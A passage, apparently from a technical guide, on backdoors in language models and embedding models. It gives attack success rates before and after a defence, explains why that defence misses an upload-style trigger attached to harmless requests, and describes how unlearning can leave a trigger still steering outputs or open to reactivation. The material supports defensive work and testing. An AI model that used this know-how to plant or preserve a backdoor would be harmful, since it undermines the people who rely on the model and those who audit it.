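| Llama-2-7B | Not tested | 82% before, 9% after |
| Gemma-2-9B | Not tested | 30% before, 4% after |
| Qwen3-8B | Not tested | 65% before, 0.01% after |
| Llama-2-70B | Not tested | 57% before, 7% after |

DeCNIP's search depends on the contrast between harmful and harmless requests. SilentCall adds its upload to a harmless request, so the search would not have that contrast to use. The experiments also gave the defender an advantage by keeping only strings that worked at least 90% as well as the original trigger. A real defender couldn't calculate that threshold without knowing the trigger.

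### Testing a repaired model

A low attack success rate can be misleading, because it counts only the behaviour that the attacker wanted. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) explains the problem for text classifiers. Suppose a trigger makes a news classifier label every article "sports". A common repair trains the model to make "sports" less likely when the trigger is present. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the other labels become more likely, and the model may now label every article with the trigger "business". The measured success rate falls to zero even though the trigger still controls the answer.

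The tester should therefore look for any difference between the model's behaviour with and without the trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* also considers attackers who have no access to the model's weights but reactivate what is left of a backdoor after cleaning. A repaired model needs a new approval, and text-only is a sensible level.

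The embedding model can have a backdoor too, and deleting passages won't remove it. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested clean fine-tuning, with and without pruning, on a backdoored embedding model. Afterwards, answers to questions with the trigger still scored 23 to 30 points lower than answers to ordinary questions, and longer training didn't consistently help. A firm whose embedding model has a backdoor should switch to one it trusts and recompute every embedding in the store, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable.
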